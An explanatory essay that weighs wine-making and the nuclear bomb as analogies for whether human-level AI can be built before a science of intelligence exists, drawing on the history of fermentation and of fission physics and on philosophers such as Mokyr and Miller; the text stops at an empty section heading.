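# Does building a technology require understanding its science? The wine-making and nuclear bomb analogies

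## The question and the kinds of knowledge involved

Historians and philosophers of technology have long asked whether people can build a technology before they understand the science behind it. The question has become pressing in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where people disagree over whether engineers can make a machine as capable as a human mind without a theory of how minds work. Wine-making has become shorthand for the view that they can, and the nuclear bomb for the view that they cannot.

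The wine-making analogy suggests that people can build a technology without understanding its science. People in Mesopotamia and elsewhere made wine for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was or that it turns sugar into alcohol. AI engineers, the argument goes, need not understand the science behind their work either. The nuclear bomb analogy suggests the opposite. Nobody developed a nuclear weapon by improving gunpowder. Physicists had to discover that atoms have nuclei, and that some nuclei split, before anyone could plan one. On this view, human-level AI will also have to wait for its science.

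The wine analogy seems to have no particular author, but others have made similar comparisons. A contributor to *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that modern machine learning is more like "ancient culinary arts and medicine" than modern chemistry. Trask, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, uses the example of ritual hand-washing, which Jews practised long before germ theory. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding being involved. That website accompanies a book warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so believing that people can build AI without understanding it does not imply optimism about the result.

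The bomb tends to come up in arguments about foresight. Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, reprinted a story by a reader, signed Dionysus, mocking early worry about superintelligent AI. In the story, a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 notices that gunpowder weapons keep getting stronger and calls for a committee to guard against explosions that could destroy a city. He is right about the distant future but can do nothing useful about it, because nobody in 1400 has heard of uranium or isotopes. The story works only if the bomb required a science that no amount of work on gunpowder would have supplied.

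### Know-how, regularities and theories

"Understanding" covers several different things, and boiling an egg is enough to separate them.

A cook who can soft-boil an egg by leaving it in boiling water for six minutes has know-how, which is knowledge of which steps produce a result, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. If the cook then weighs and times a few dozen eggs and makes a table of cooking time by weight, the table records a measured regularity. This is a reliable quantitative relation found by testing, without an explanation of why it holds. The table will also work for eggs whose weights fall between those the cook tested.

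An explanatory theory describes the mechanism behind a result well enough to predict what happens in conditions not yet tried. For the egg, the theory is that heat spreads inwards from the shell and that each protein sets at its own temperature. The time heat needs to spread grows with the square of the distance, so an egg twice as wide should take about four times as long to cook. The theory also predicts that an egg boiled in an open pot on the summit of Everest should never get a firm white, because water boils there at about 70°C and the main protein in the white needs about 80°C to set. A table of cooking times made at sea level could not be used to predict this.

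The economic historian Joel Mokyr classifies knowledge differently in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). Propositional knowledge is knowledge about nature, whether a physicist or a sailor holds it. Prescriptive knowledge consists of techniques, which take the form of instructions, like a recipe. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. The narrowest base contains only the fact that the technique works, and the cook with the six-minute rule is in roughly that position. The table of timings widens the base, and the theory of heat and proteins widens it much more. A technique can therefore have a fairly wide epistemic base without any explanatory theory, which people overlook when they talk as though the only options were blind luck and full science.

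Mokyr uses the idea mainly to explain what happens after an invention. People can discover a technique with a narrow base through luck or persistence, but they then struggle to improve it, adapt it to new circumstances, or tell which variations aren't worth trying. He thinks this is a large part of why inventions before about 1800 tended to bring a burst of progress that then stalled, while growth after the Industrial Revolution continued.

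### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that technology needs science may mean that theory is always necessary, so that nothing works until someone can explain it, or that theory is usually necessary. They may mean only that theory makes invention faster or cheaper. Or they may mean that theory is sufficient, so that the technology follows without much further invention.

Wine is a counterexample to the claim that building a technology always requires understanding its science, because people made wine before microbiology existed. The example shows that AI might arrive before a theory of intelligence, but it is not itself a reason to think that it will.

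The bomb cannot show that building a technology always requires understanding its science, because any number of cases in which theory came first would still allow for an exception, and wine is one. The dates do not even show that the bomb itself needed theory, only that the physics came first. Showing that the physics was necessary requires an argument for why trial and error would have failed, and there is a good one for the bomb.

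Most writers defend something in between. The physicist David Deutsch holds that technological progress has depended on explanatory knowledge since the Enlightenment, a claim that does not cover the much older practice of wine-making. The philosopher James Ladyman allows that people could develop ploughs, wheels, bandages and knives without much theory, but not electronic devices, spacecraft or weapons of mass destruction. David Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, quotes both and objects that neither explains what distinguishes the things that needed theory from those that did not. The objection is fair, because without that explanation nobody can say whether a new technology needs theory.

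### The linear model

The linear model of innovation is the best-known account in which science comes first. Basic research makes discoveries, applied research finds uses for them, development turns them into a product, and production follows. People usually trace the model to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, who had directed the United States' wartime research effort. The report urged the government to keep funding basic science in peacetime and called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress", but the sequence of stages came mostly from later economists and officials. The United States bombed Hiroshima weeks after the report appeared, and the atomic bomb was a strong example of technology that grew out of basic science.

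The main objection is that innovation seldom runs in that order. In their 1986 essay *An Overview of Innovation*, Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg argued that innovation normally begins with a design. Engineers draw on existing knowledge, turn to research when they get stuck, and repeatedly return to earlier steps. Often the device comes first and scientists then try to explain it. A 2021 column in Quanta Magazine expressed the hope that present "creative tinkering" in AI, quantum devices and genetic editing would eventually lead to a deeper understanding of the world, which reverses the order of the linear model. Few people still defend that model as a general description of how technology comes about, although basic research is still useful and some technologies did follow Bush's order closely.

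### Miller's argument that science is neither necessary nor sufficient

Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick and a pupil of Karl Popper, argues that theoretical science does not supply technology with any solutions. This is a stronger claim than most critics of the linear model make.

He uses examples to argue that technology doesn't require scientific understanding. Beavers build dams. Cooks, farmers and metal-workers did their jobs long before there was any chemistry to apply. Spectacle-makers produced the telescope by experimenting with lenses, without help from theoretical optics.

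He argues that understanding the science is not sufficient for building a technology. Engineers had known the basic science of fuel cells for over a century without being able to mass-produce an efficient one. Virologists sequenced the genome of HIV within a few years of identifying the virus, but a quarter of a century later there was still no effective vaccine. By contrast, people who knew nothing about the smallpox virus's DNA developed a vaccine for it.

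A point of logic underlies the examples. A scientific law has the form "whenever A happens, C follows", so anyone given A can deduce C. But an engineer starts with the result she wants, C, and needs to find an A that will produce it, which she can't deduce from the law. Miller compares her to someone trying to find the title of a tune in his head using a catalogue arranged by title. She has to guess, and can then use theory to rule out guesses that would fail without trying them. Miller writes that "Science does not prescribe, but it proscribes". He asked several engineers how they would design a mechanical model, like one in a Kyoto museum, that pushes an object slowly along a track and returns it quickly. All of them knew classical mechanics well, but only one could give an adequate answer.

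He admits an exception. The period *t* of a simple pendulum depends on its length *l* and on the strength of gravity *g*:

t = 2π√(l/g)

Here the engineer can rearrange the equation to l = t²g/4π² and find that a pendulum with a two-second period must be about 99 centimetres long. Miller calls this case unusual, but it is probably less so than he suggests, since the gas law and Ohm's law have the same form, as he notes, and engineers rearrange equations like these every day to choose the size of a part. He seems to be right, though, that no rearrangement would have given anyone the idea of a pendulum. His argument seriously weakens the claim that theory is sufficient. In an earlier text of the lecture, Miller (2007) concluded that science is "not sufficient"; by 2023 he had changed this to "often not sufficient", which fits the pendulum better.

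Some of his historical evidence is weaker than it looks. He relies heavily on Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and in 1933 dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". But nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938, so Rutherford lacked the crucial piece of theory. The physicist George Thomson is a better example. In 1940, when fission was already known, a group he chaired advised the British government that work on atomic energy was probably "a wild goose chase".

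The argument against necessity is weaker. Beavers and cooks show that some technologies need no theory, but Deutsch and Ladyman already grant this. Of the technologies they have in mind, Miller writes that he does not see why people could not have developed them, much more slowly, "by relentless trial and error", as they developed bicycles and beer. This is close to a bare assertion. Relentless trial and error is practical only when trials are not too expensive or dangerous, and Miller himself concedes, late in the paper, that theoretical criticism of designs has become "in many cases unavoidable" because direct tests now cost and risk so much. Theory may therefore be necessary in practice even if it is not logically necessary.

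He also takes the goal for granted, since his engineer starts out knowing which C she wants. Wine-makers did know, because crushed grapes ferment if left standing, and anyone who drank the result had a C to aim at. But nobody ever came across a small nuclear explosion. Miller allows that atomic theory "suggested" a vast store of energy inside the atom without showing how to release it, and he counts this as a mere hint. A person in 1900 without that theory would have had nothing to look for.

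### Building, improving and controlling

Arguments over the two analogies also tend to conflate three tasks: building a technology, which means getting it to work at all; improving it, which means making it work better; and controlling it, which means predicting and limiting what it does. Each may need different knowledge. For example, someone with no theory can soft-boil an egg at the first or second attempt. Improving the result is not much harder, because the cook can see each time whether the yolk is too runny. But a few eggs carry salmonella, which the cook cannot see or taste. Most soft-boiled eggs do no harm, and when one does, the illness starts hours or days after the meal, when other foods could also be the cause. Years of cooking good eggs would therefore teach the cook very little about that risk.

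So evidence about one task does not carry over to another. In 2012, a LessWrong reader replied to MinibearRex's repost of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, objecting to the claim that progress requires true understanding: "You can build things you don't understand." As evidence, the reader said that machine learning routinely produces working algorithms that people do not understand. That is a good reply about building, but it leaves open whether anyone can keep such a thing safe.

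### When an analogy carries weight

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are probably alike in some other way. The conclusion usually does not follow with certainty, and the degree of support varies from one argument to the next. Alexander's answer to the Constantinople story was that people can choose a comparison to support either conclusion. Worrying about AI looks foolish if it is compared to a Byzantine worrying about nuclear weapons, but wise if it is compared to a Byzantine worrying about Ottoman cannon.

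One response is to use analogies only to suggest things to try. A reader commenting on *Failure by Analogy*, another LessWrong post, defended them as a "guess generator": birds flap and fly, so flapping is worth trying in a flying machine, as long as nobody assumes it will work. That is sensible, but people who cite wine or the bomb usually want the analogy to do more than suggest a guess.

An analogy supports further conclusions only if the two cases share causes. Mary Hesse's 1966 study of analogy in science, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, found that in fruitful analogies the corresponding parts are similar and causal relations connect the parts within each case. Which similarities matter also depends on the question. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of a hammer and a mask with similar texture and colouring. That similarity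 doesn't help in estimating how much effort it takes to carry the hammer around, but it matters to someone choosing a wall ornament.

Wine-makers and AI engineers are both ignorant of a mechanism, but that similarity alone is weak evidence that AI can be built without understanding its science. Wine-makers succeeded because yeast already living on the grapes made the wine without anyone designing it, and because they could taste each batch and keep what they liked. The wine analogy supports the same conclusion about AI to the extent that AI engineers also have a process that works without being designed and a way to judge the results. To the extent that they lack both, the bomb analogy supports the opposite conclusion.

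## Wine in Mesopotamia: fermentation without microbiology

The oldest evidence of wine in the Near East comes from Georgia, although people who use the wine analogy often set it further south, in Mesopotamia. In *Early Neolithic wine of Georgia in the South Caucasus*, McGovern, Jalabadze and colleagues (2017) tested pottery from two late Stone Age villages for tartaric acid, the main chemical marker of grapes in that region. At one village, Gadachrili Gora, five of the 18 jars they sampled held more of the acid than the soil around them, and they date the earliest wine to about 6000–5800 BC. The oldest evidence before that came from Hajji Firuz Tepe in the Zagros Mountains of Iran, where six jars of about nine litres each stood in a kitchen floor in about 5400–5000 BC. A drink from Jiahu in China is older than both, at about 7000 BC, but its makers mixed the grapes with hawthorn fruit, rice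 and honey.

The Georgian evidence is good but not conclusive. *Between domestication and civilization*, a study of early farming, points out that crab apples and hawthorn also contain tartaric acid. Excavators at the Georgian sites have found no grape pips that they could date to the same period, but they did find plenty of ancient grape pollen, which the wind carries only a short way.

The everyday drink in southern Mesopotamia was beer. Vines grow poorly in the low, humid south, and Robinson (2006), in *Mesopotamia*, thinks this explains the poetic local name for wine, "beer of the mountains". The rich imported wine. According to Michel (2024), in *Wine, a drink for the elite in Mesopotamia*, the city of Uruk was buying it from the Aleppo region before 3000 BC, and in the 18th century BC boats carried hundreds of jars at a time down the Euphrates to the royal palace at Mari.

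This correction doesn't weaken the analogy, because yeast ferments both drinks and nobody in the region knew that yeast was alive. Beer may even be the better example, because making it takes more chemical steps and brewers knew none of the chemistry. Yeast can ferment the sugar in grape juice directly, but it can't ferment the starch in grain. A brewer first has to let some barley sprout, so that the grain produces enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions), and then soak the sprouted grain so that the enzymes break the starch into sugar.

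### What the scribes wrote down

Hundreds of clay tablets mention beer, but they contain little about how to make it. Damerow (2012), in *Sumerian Beer*, explains that most of them are accounts. Scribes recorded how much barley a brewer received and how much beer he delivered, for readers who already knew how beer was brewed. The Code of Hammurabi, the Babylonian law collection, covers the sale of beer in taverns but not how to brew it. The texts on wine that Michel describes are mostly about buying, storing and serving it.

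The fullest description of brewing is the *Hymn to Ninkasi*, a poem to the goddess of beer that survives in copies from about 1800 BC. Ninkasi bakes *bappir*, a barley product whose nature scholars still dispute. She waters the sprouting grain, soaks it in a jar, spreads the cooked mash on reed mats to cool, and pours out the filtered beer. The poem doesn't explain how to stop the barley sprouting at the right moment or when to combine the *bappir* with the malt, and its lines on brewing don't mention yeast. Damerow warns that translators have filled these gaps with modern chemistry that the brewers didn't have. He thinks Sumerian beer may have contained very little alcohol.

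So the texts are poor evidence of what brewers believed about fermentation. The better reason to think they had no correct theory is that a yeast cell is only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Brewers could see yeast in bulk, as froth and sediment, but nobody could see that it consisted of living cells without a microscope.

### How grape juice becomes wine

The maker crushes the grapes and puts them in a vessel. This mixes the juice with microbes from the skins and equipment, including yeasts, which are single-celled fungi. The review *Diversity and adaptive evolution of Saccharomyces wine yeast* reports more than 40 yeast species in crushed grapes. One of them, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, carries out most of the fermentation. The same species ferments beer and raises bread.

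The yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* is scarce when wine begins to ferment. Goddard and Greig (2015) report that the whole *Saccharomyces* group makes up less than one in 20,000 of the fungi on ripe grapes, even in vineyards. Other yeasts begin the fermentation, and *S. cerevisiae* usually becomes abundant only after several days. Goddard and Greig think the wine-maker unknowingly helps it do so. Crushing many grapes together makes all the microbes compete for one pool of sugar, which favours fast growth over efficient growth. The vessel also keeps oxygen out and keeps heat, alcohol and carbon dioxide in.

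*S. cerevisiae* copes well with those conditions because it ferments sugar even when it has oxygen, a habit that biologists call the Crabtree effect. Fermentation extracts only about a tenth as much usable energy from sugar as respiration does, but it extracts it faster. For glucose, the overall reaction is:

C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Fermentation turns each molecule of glucose into two of ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and two of carbon dioxide. At most, 180 grams of glucose can produce 92 grams of ethanol, and the other 88 grams leave as gas. Ripe grape juice might contain 200 grams of sugar per litre, enough to make about 102 grams of ethanol. A millilitre of ethanol weighs 0.79 grams, so this is about 130 millilitres, and the wine could reach about 13% alcohol by volume.

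Yeast makes less ethanol than the theoretical maximum because it uses some of the sugar to grow. Hagman, Säll and colleagues (2013), in *Yeast “Make-Accumulate-Consume” Life Strategy Evolved as a Multi-Step Process*, grew more than forty yeast species in well-aired fermenters. *S. cerevisiae* made about 0.39 grams of ethanol per gram of glucose, compared with a theoretical limit of 0.51. It would get closer to the limit in a closed vat. A related yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, grew about as fast on the same sugar but made no ethanol. Grape juice would not become wine if yeasts like *K. lactis* always outcompeted the others in the vat.

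*S. cerevisiae* is usually said to outcompete other microbes by poisoning them with ethanol, which it tolerates better than most. It can then consume the ethanol itself if oxygen returns. Hagman and colleagues treat this as the reason the yeast evolved to make ethanol. Goddard and Greig are less sure. They put the competitive benefit of ethanol in fermenting wine at only about 2%, and some rival yeasts carry on until the alcohol passes 9%. Alcohol does help keep many bacteria out of the finished wine, but Goddard and Greig also note that spontaneous fermentations often get "stuck", with no fermenting microbe taking over and very little alcohol produced.

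### What the makers knew

Ancient winemakers had a good deal of know-how, much of it about vessels. The jars at Hajji Firuz had narrow necks, and excavators found pieces of clay nearby that would have fitted as stoppers. Sealing matters because the bacteria that turn alcohol into vinegar need air. The jars were also partly sunk in the floor, which would have kept the wine cool. They contained traces of tree resin, which slows the change to vinegar or, failing that, hides the taste. By about 4000 BC, people at Areni in Armenia were pressing grapes on plaster floors that drained into underground jars.

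Later handlers knew how to rescue or strengthen a wine. Michel describes servants at Mari decanting and filtering it and adding honey, which sweetened it and restarted the fermentation. We can explain that the honey gave the yeast more sugar, but people at the palace only needed to know that honey made the wine stronger.

The best evidence of what brewers had to know how to do comes from an experiment. Damerow describes how a team of archaeologists and brewing specialists from Munich excavated Tall Bazi, a 13th-century BC settlement in northern Syria, and then tried to brew with the equipment and conditions they found there. They sprouted barley for four days, stirring it twice a day, and found that the 60°C heat of a summer roof would dry it. They ground the malt, mixed it with about eight parts of water, stirred it for 15 minutes at 34°C and added yeast. After 36 hours at 24°C they had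 a pleasant beer that kept for more than two months. The experiment shows that this method would have worked at Tall Bazi, but nobody knows whether the inhabitants used it.

The yeast could have come from the previous batch. The Munich team suggested that brewers first relied on spontaneous fermentation and later moved some of the foam from one brew to the next. Wine-makers can do something similar with a method from the University of Yamanashi, described by Japan's science and technology agency, JST. They start about a kilogram of grapes ten days early, build up the volume in stages, and add a little of the result to the main vat. People who save some of a good batch to start the next one are in effect breeding yeast, and they don't need to know that yeast exists to do it.

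The makers could follow fermentation by sight and sound. When researchers covered shop-bought raisins with water for *Adaptation of yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae to grape-skin environment*, all but one of the samples turned cloudy and bubbled within a few days. The *Hymn to Ninkasi* mentions a fermenting vat "which makes a pleasant sound". People could then judge the finished drink by smell and taste. The music director at Mari wrote to the king's buyer: "This wine stinks! It is unfit for consumption."

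### What Pasteur, Hansen and Buchner added

Chemists measured fermentation before they could explain it. By 1815 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had worked out that sugar splits into roughly equal weights of alcohol and carbon dioxide, which is nearly the sum above, but he hadn't established what split it. With better microscopes, researchers soon found that yeast was alive. Barnett, in *Beginnings of microbiology and biochemistry*, describes how famous scientists ridiculed the idea and held the subject back. In 1839 two leading chemists, Friedrich Wöhler and Justus von Liebig, mocked it in an anonymous skit about tiny animals that swallowed sugar and excreted alcohol. Yeast isn't an animal, but it does take in sugar and release alcohol.

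Louis Pasteur settled most of the argument in the 1850s and 1860s by showing that living yeast ferments sugar to alcohol and that other microbes make other products, such as the lactic acid in sour milk. *Experiments and new views on the nature of fermentations* (1861) reported that yeast can live with or without free oxygen. People already knew how to make wine, but Pasteur's work helped them prevent spoilage by showing that wine sours when the wrong microbes grow in it. Winemakers could now look for these microbes under a microscope before the taste changed, and kill them by heating the wine to 50–60°C, the treatment we call pasteurisation.

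People could make alcoholic drinks without understanding fermentation, and they could also find a way to preserve them by trial and error. Sake brewers in Japan were heating their drink to preserve it by the 16th century. But trial and error had not shown that the same treatment would protect French wine and cow's milk. Pasteur's explanation made that an obvious thing to try.

Pasteur had attributed bad beer to bacteria. Emil Christian Hansen, a Danish botanist at the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen, found that unwanted yeasts also caused spoilage, and that they looked much like the brewing yeast under the microscope. To separate them, he counted the cells in a sample and diluted it until a small measure would contain one cell or none. He then let single cells multiply in sterile liquid. In 1883 Carlsberg began brewing with yeast descended from one cell.

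Reusing foam had been a rough version of the same idea, but it carried over any contaminants along with the yeast, and brewers could not tell good yeast from bad until the beer was ready. Hansen's method improved on this and gave brewers control, because it supplied the same yeast every time.

In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice, and found that the juice fermented sugar without living cells. He concluded that fermentation does not require "such a complicated apparatus" as the yeast cell, and attributed it to a dissolved protein he named zymase. Later work showed that zymase was about a dozen enzymes working in sequence. Although the discovery was very important to biochemistry, it had little effect on wine-makers, who went on using whole yeast.

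The practical benefit came much later, in engineering yeast to make products other than wine. *The advances in creating Crabtree-negative Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a review of yeast engineering, describes how biologists delete the genes for enzymes on the route to ethanol, so that the yeast turns its sugar into lactic acid, succinic acid or other chemicals instead. Biologists used their knowledge of the enzymes to choose which genes to remove, and so got yeast to make chemicals it does not naturally produce in quantity.

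Science mainly made winemaking more reliable. Large wineries now often use laboratory yeast and add sulphites as preservatives, which Inside Science, a science news service, credits with a more consistent taste. But *Indigenous Georgian Wine-Associated Yeasts and Grape Cultivars to Edit the Wine Quality* describes family wineries in Georgia that successfully make wine without commercial yeast or sulphur dioxide. Scientific understanding has not given winemakers complete control either, as *Dekkera* yeasts remain a major cause of spoilage worldwide, according to *Independent Evolution of Winner Traits without Whole Genome Duplication in Dekkera Yeasts*.

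Mokyr's claim that techniques tend to stall when people know little about why they work fits wine spoilage fairly well. People at the palace of Mari complained about bad wine some 3,600 years before Pasteur studied the problem. The claim fits the improvement of grapevines less well. Wild vines are either male or female, and only the females fruit. Growers gradually replaced them with self-fertilising vines that bear far more fruit, and there are now some 8,000 to 10,000 cultivated varieties. Much of that improvement came before anyone understood heredity.

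### Why ignorance was affordable

Wine had several advantages that a new technology might lack, and the first is that it can happen by accident. Once people stored fruit in jars, they would have come across wine sooner or later. *Postharvest Water Loss of Wine Grape* suggests that the first wine came from partly dried grapes left in a pot. But Goddard and Greig point out that nature offers no good supply of alcohol, so people have to make it, and that researchers have debunked the well-known stories of elephants getting drunk on fallen fruit.

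Kyoto University's *How to turn water into wine, with raisins* (2025) describes a test of a similar idea. Researchers dried grapes for 28 days, soaked them in water without adding yeast, and left the bottles at room temperature for two weeks. All three bottles of sun-dried raisins fermented, compared with one of three bottles of incubator-dried raisins and two of three bottles of raisins dried by both methods. The trial was very small, and the researchers don't know how the yeast reached the raisins. An accidental fermentation like this gave people a method to repeat and a result to aim for.

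The wine-maker's largest advantage was pre-existing machinery, meaning working parts that nature or earlier makers already supply, so the maker need not design them. A yeast cell contains all the enzymes that turn sugar into alcohol, along with everything needed to build them, power them and adjust them to conditions. Hagman and colleagues argue that yeast's way of living evolved in several steps over more than a hundred million years. Goddard and Greig suspect that it may not have evolved for fruit, but the wine-maker can use the machinery whatever it evolved for.

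Yeast also multiplies on its own. A brewer who wants twenty times as much can feed it and wait, whereas a potter who wants twenty jars has to make each one. The brewer only has to provide the right conditions, and a few rules about warmth, air and time are enough to do that. Brewers don't have to make the enzymes that split starch either, because barley produces them to feed its own seedling.

Ethanol can also be made without yeast. Since the 1940s, factories have made it by passing steam and ethylene, a gas obtained from oil, over an acid catalyst at about 300°C and 60 or more times atmospheric pressure. The molecule is identical to the one in wine, but without yeast to make it, chemists had to choose the ingredients, catalyst and conditions themselves. Nobody was going to discover this process by accident, as people could discover wine by leaving grapes in a jar. Whether people can make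 ethanol without knowing chemistry therefore depends on what they have to start with.

Failure also did little harm. If a nine-litre jar spoiled, the household probably had others. Vines slowed learning because they take at least three years to fruit and then give one harvest a year, but many households could each try something slightly different. Brewers could experiment more often, since they could store grain all year and, with a method like the one at Tall Bazi, finish a batch in a week or two.

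Lastly, makers could judge every attempt and learn from even a poor one. Half-fermented juice is fizzy and slightly alcoholic, so a beginner gets intermediate feedback, meaning a visible sign that an incomplete or poor attempt is closer to success than the last one. But taste reveals only some of what matters. Roman cooks boiled grape juice down in lead pans and used the syrup to sweeten and preserve wine. The lead added sweetness, so a maker who judged by taste would have kept using lead pans, and the poisoning, like salmonella from an egg, was hard to trace to its source.

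European wine-makers were still adding lead compounds in the 1690s, when Eberhard Gockel, a physician in Ulm, noticed that monks who drank no wine escaped a painful colic that struck the others. He traced the colic to the lead. Gockel had no theory of how lead harms the body, so controlling the danger did not strictly require one, but it took well over a thousand years for someone to make the necessary comparison between drinkers and non-drinkers.

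### Is wine a special case?

A critic can dismiss the analogy by arguing that these advantages made wine-making unusually easy. A defender can reply that many useful processes were easy in the same way. Bread, vinegar, cheese and yoghurt all depend on microbes that people used without knowing about them. The smallpox vaccine, which Miller cites as a success without knowledge of the virus's DNA, relied on an immune system that no doctor could have designed. Animal breeding similarly relies on heredity and growth, and some writers use it as an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

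The defender's reply shows that wine is not an isolated case. But in each of the examples, a working mechanism already existed, and people could see or taste whether it had done what they wanted, or at least find out before long. The examples also leave out things people wanted and failed to make, such as a cure for plague, so we can't use them to judge how often people can build something without understanding the science.

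The defender can also argue that people, as well as nature, can supply the machinery. A baker who opens a packet of dried yeast benefits from Hansen's work without having heard of him. As the stock of ready-made parts grows, later makers can do without knowledge that earlier ones needed. This makes the analogy more widely useful, but it also weakens it. The packet exists only because somebody understood yeast, so a technology can need science even when the person who finally builds it knows none.

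## The nuclear bomb: a weapon that followed from physics

The bombing of Hiroshima came only thirteen years after the discovery of the neutron. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing it was alive. The bomb's developers, by contrast, knew early on, at least roughly, which particles they were dealing with, and they had reasons to expect an explosion long before anyone had seen one.

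### From the neutron to the Manhattan Project

By the 1920s physicists knew that an atom has a tiny, dense nucleus surrounded by electrons. In 1932 James Chadwick confirmed that the nucleus also contains neutrons, particles with about the same mass as protons but no electric charge. Nuclei repel protons, because both are positively charged, but they do not repel neutrons, so physicists had a new way to get inside a nucleus and change it.

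Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, soon thought of a use for this. According to *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, he was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and released more than one could sustain a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb. He didn't know of any such element. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and the patent he filed in 1934 relied partly on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes testing indium in 1938 and then giving up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

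The next day, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted a paper reporting that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element just over half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They named the process fission. Szilard heard about the discovery in January and cancelled his letter to the Admiralty.

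Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. They thought they had made two new elements, numbers 93 and 94, and Nagamiya (2026) points out in *The Atomic Bomb* that Fermi included them in his 1938 Nobel lecture. So people first produced fission by accident, much as they first produced wine. But anyone who drinks wine can tell that something has been made, whereas only an expert chemist could detect the traces of barium that fission left, and those traces made no sense without a theory of the nucleus.

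A chain reaction also required the splitting nucleus to release neutrons. Fermi, who had by then moved to Columbia University in New York, put the chance of that at about 10%. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium to use as a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Later measurements gave an average of about 2.5 neutrons per fission.

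It was still unclear how much uranium a bomb would need. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had been working on the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and had assumed it would be tons. In early 1940 Frisch, who was now also in Birmingham, asked what would happen if they used only uranium-235. This is the lighter of uranium's two main isotopes (versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons) and makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. They estimated that the critical mass would be about 600 grams. In March 1940 they wrote a memorandum for the British government, explaining that an aircraft could carry such a bomb.

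By mid-1941, a committee chaired by the physicist George Thomson had concluded from calculations and laboratory measurements that a bomb was practicable. Nobody had yet set off even a small nuclear explosion.

Britain was under bombardment and short of money, so it could not build the factories needed to separate the uranium. It sent the committee's reports to Washington, and in August 1942 the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. Britain had the crucial calculation first but could not build the bomb, which supports Miller's view that science is not sufficient for technology.

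### Why better gunpowder would not have led there

Gunpowder and TNT release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms together. The nuclei don't change. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 electronvolts, a unit that physicists use for energies on this scale, while a nucleus of uranium-235 releases about 200 million when it splits. The molecule and the nucleus weigh about the same, so the comparison also holds by weight:

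- 1 kg of TNT releases about 4 × 10⁶ joules
- 1 kg of uranium-235, if every nucleus splits, releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules

The second figure is about 20 million times the first, which makes a kilogram of uranium-235 equivalent to some 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

Chemists could do very little to close that gap. Centuries of work on explosives since gunpowder have roughly doubled the energy per kilogram. Petrol does better because it takes its oxygen from the air, but it still releases only about ten times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Chemical reactions don't change the nucleus, which is also why alchemists never turned lead into gold.

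A large enough heap of ordinary explosives can still wreck much of a city. In 1917 a munitions ship exploded in the harbour at Halifax, Canada, with the force of nearly 3,000 tonnes of TNT, killing almost 2,000 people. So the worried engineer in the Constantinople story might have seen gunpowder destroy a district if someone had been careless with a very large store of it. But no improvement to gunpowder would have put the force of thousands of tonnes of TNT into a bomb that one aeroplane could carry.

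Another reader's comment in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* makes the same point about buildings. A Stone Age builder can't reach the height of a modern skyscraper by piling up more rocks, because rock isn't strong enough in that shape. He needs steel, and the chemistry of iron ore doesn't seem related to towers. Similarly, before physicists discovered radioactivity in 1896, people used uranium mainly to colour glass and pottery glazes, and a gunsmith who wanted a more powerful explosive had no reason to try it.

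### The multiplication factor

If the gunsmith had tried uranium, he would have seen little to encourage him. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, but some escape through the surface of the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. After *n* generations, the neutron population is *k*ⁿ times its original size.

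Small differences in *k* have large effects over many generations. If *k* is 0.9, after 100 generations the population shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original size. If *k* is 1.1, it grows to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times its original size. In a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, 100 generations take about a millionth of a second.

A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escape and *k* is higher. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. Below it, any chain reaction dies out. Unlike half-fermented grape juice, half a critical mass would seem like an ordinary lump of metal to anyone without instruments, with no sign of what a larger amount would do.

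Just past the threshold, the experimenter would be in great danger. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, physicists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, knew the theory well. They died of radiation sickness in 1945 and 1946, respectively, each after an experiment with a piece of plutonium briefly crossed the threshold. An experimenter without the theory would have had no warning that adding the next piece of metal was more dangerous than adding the previous one.

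### How theory made progress visible

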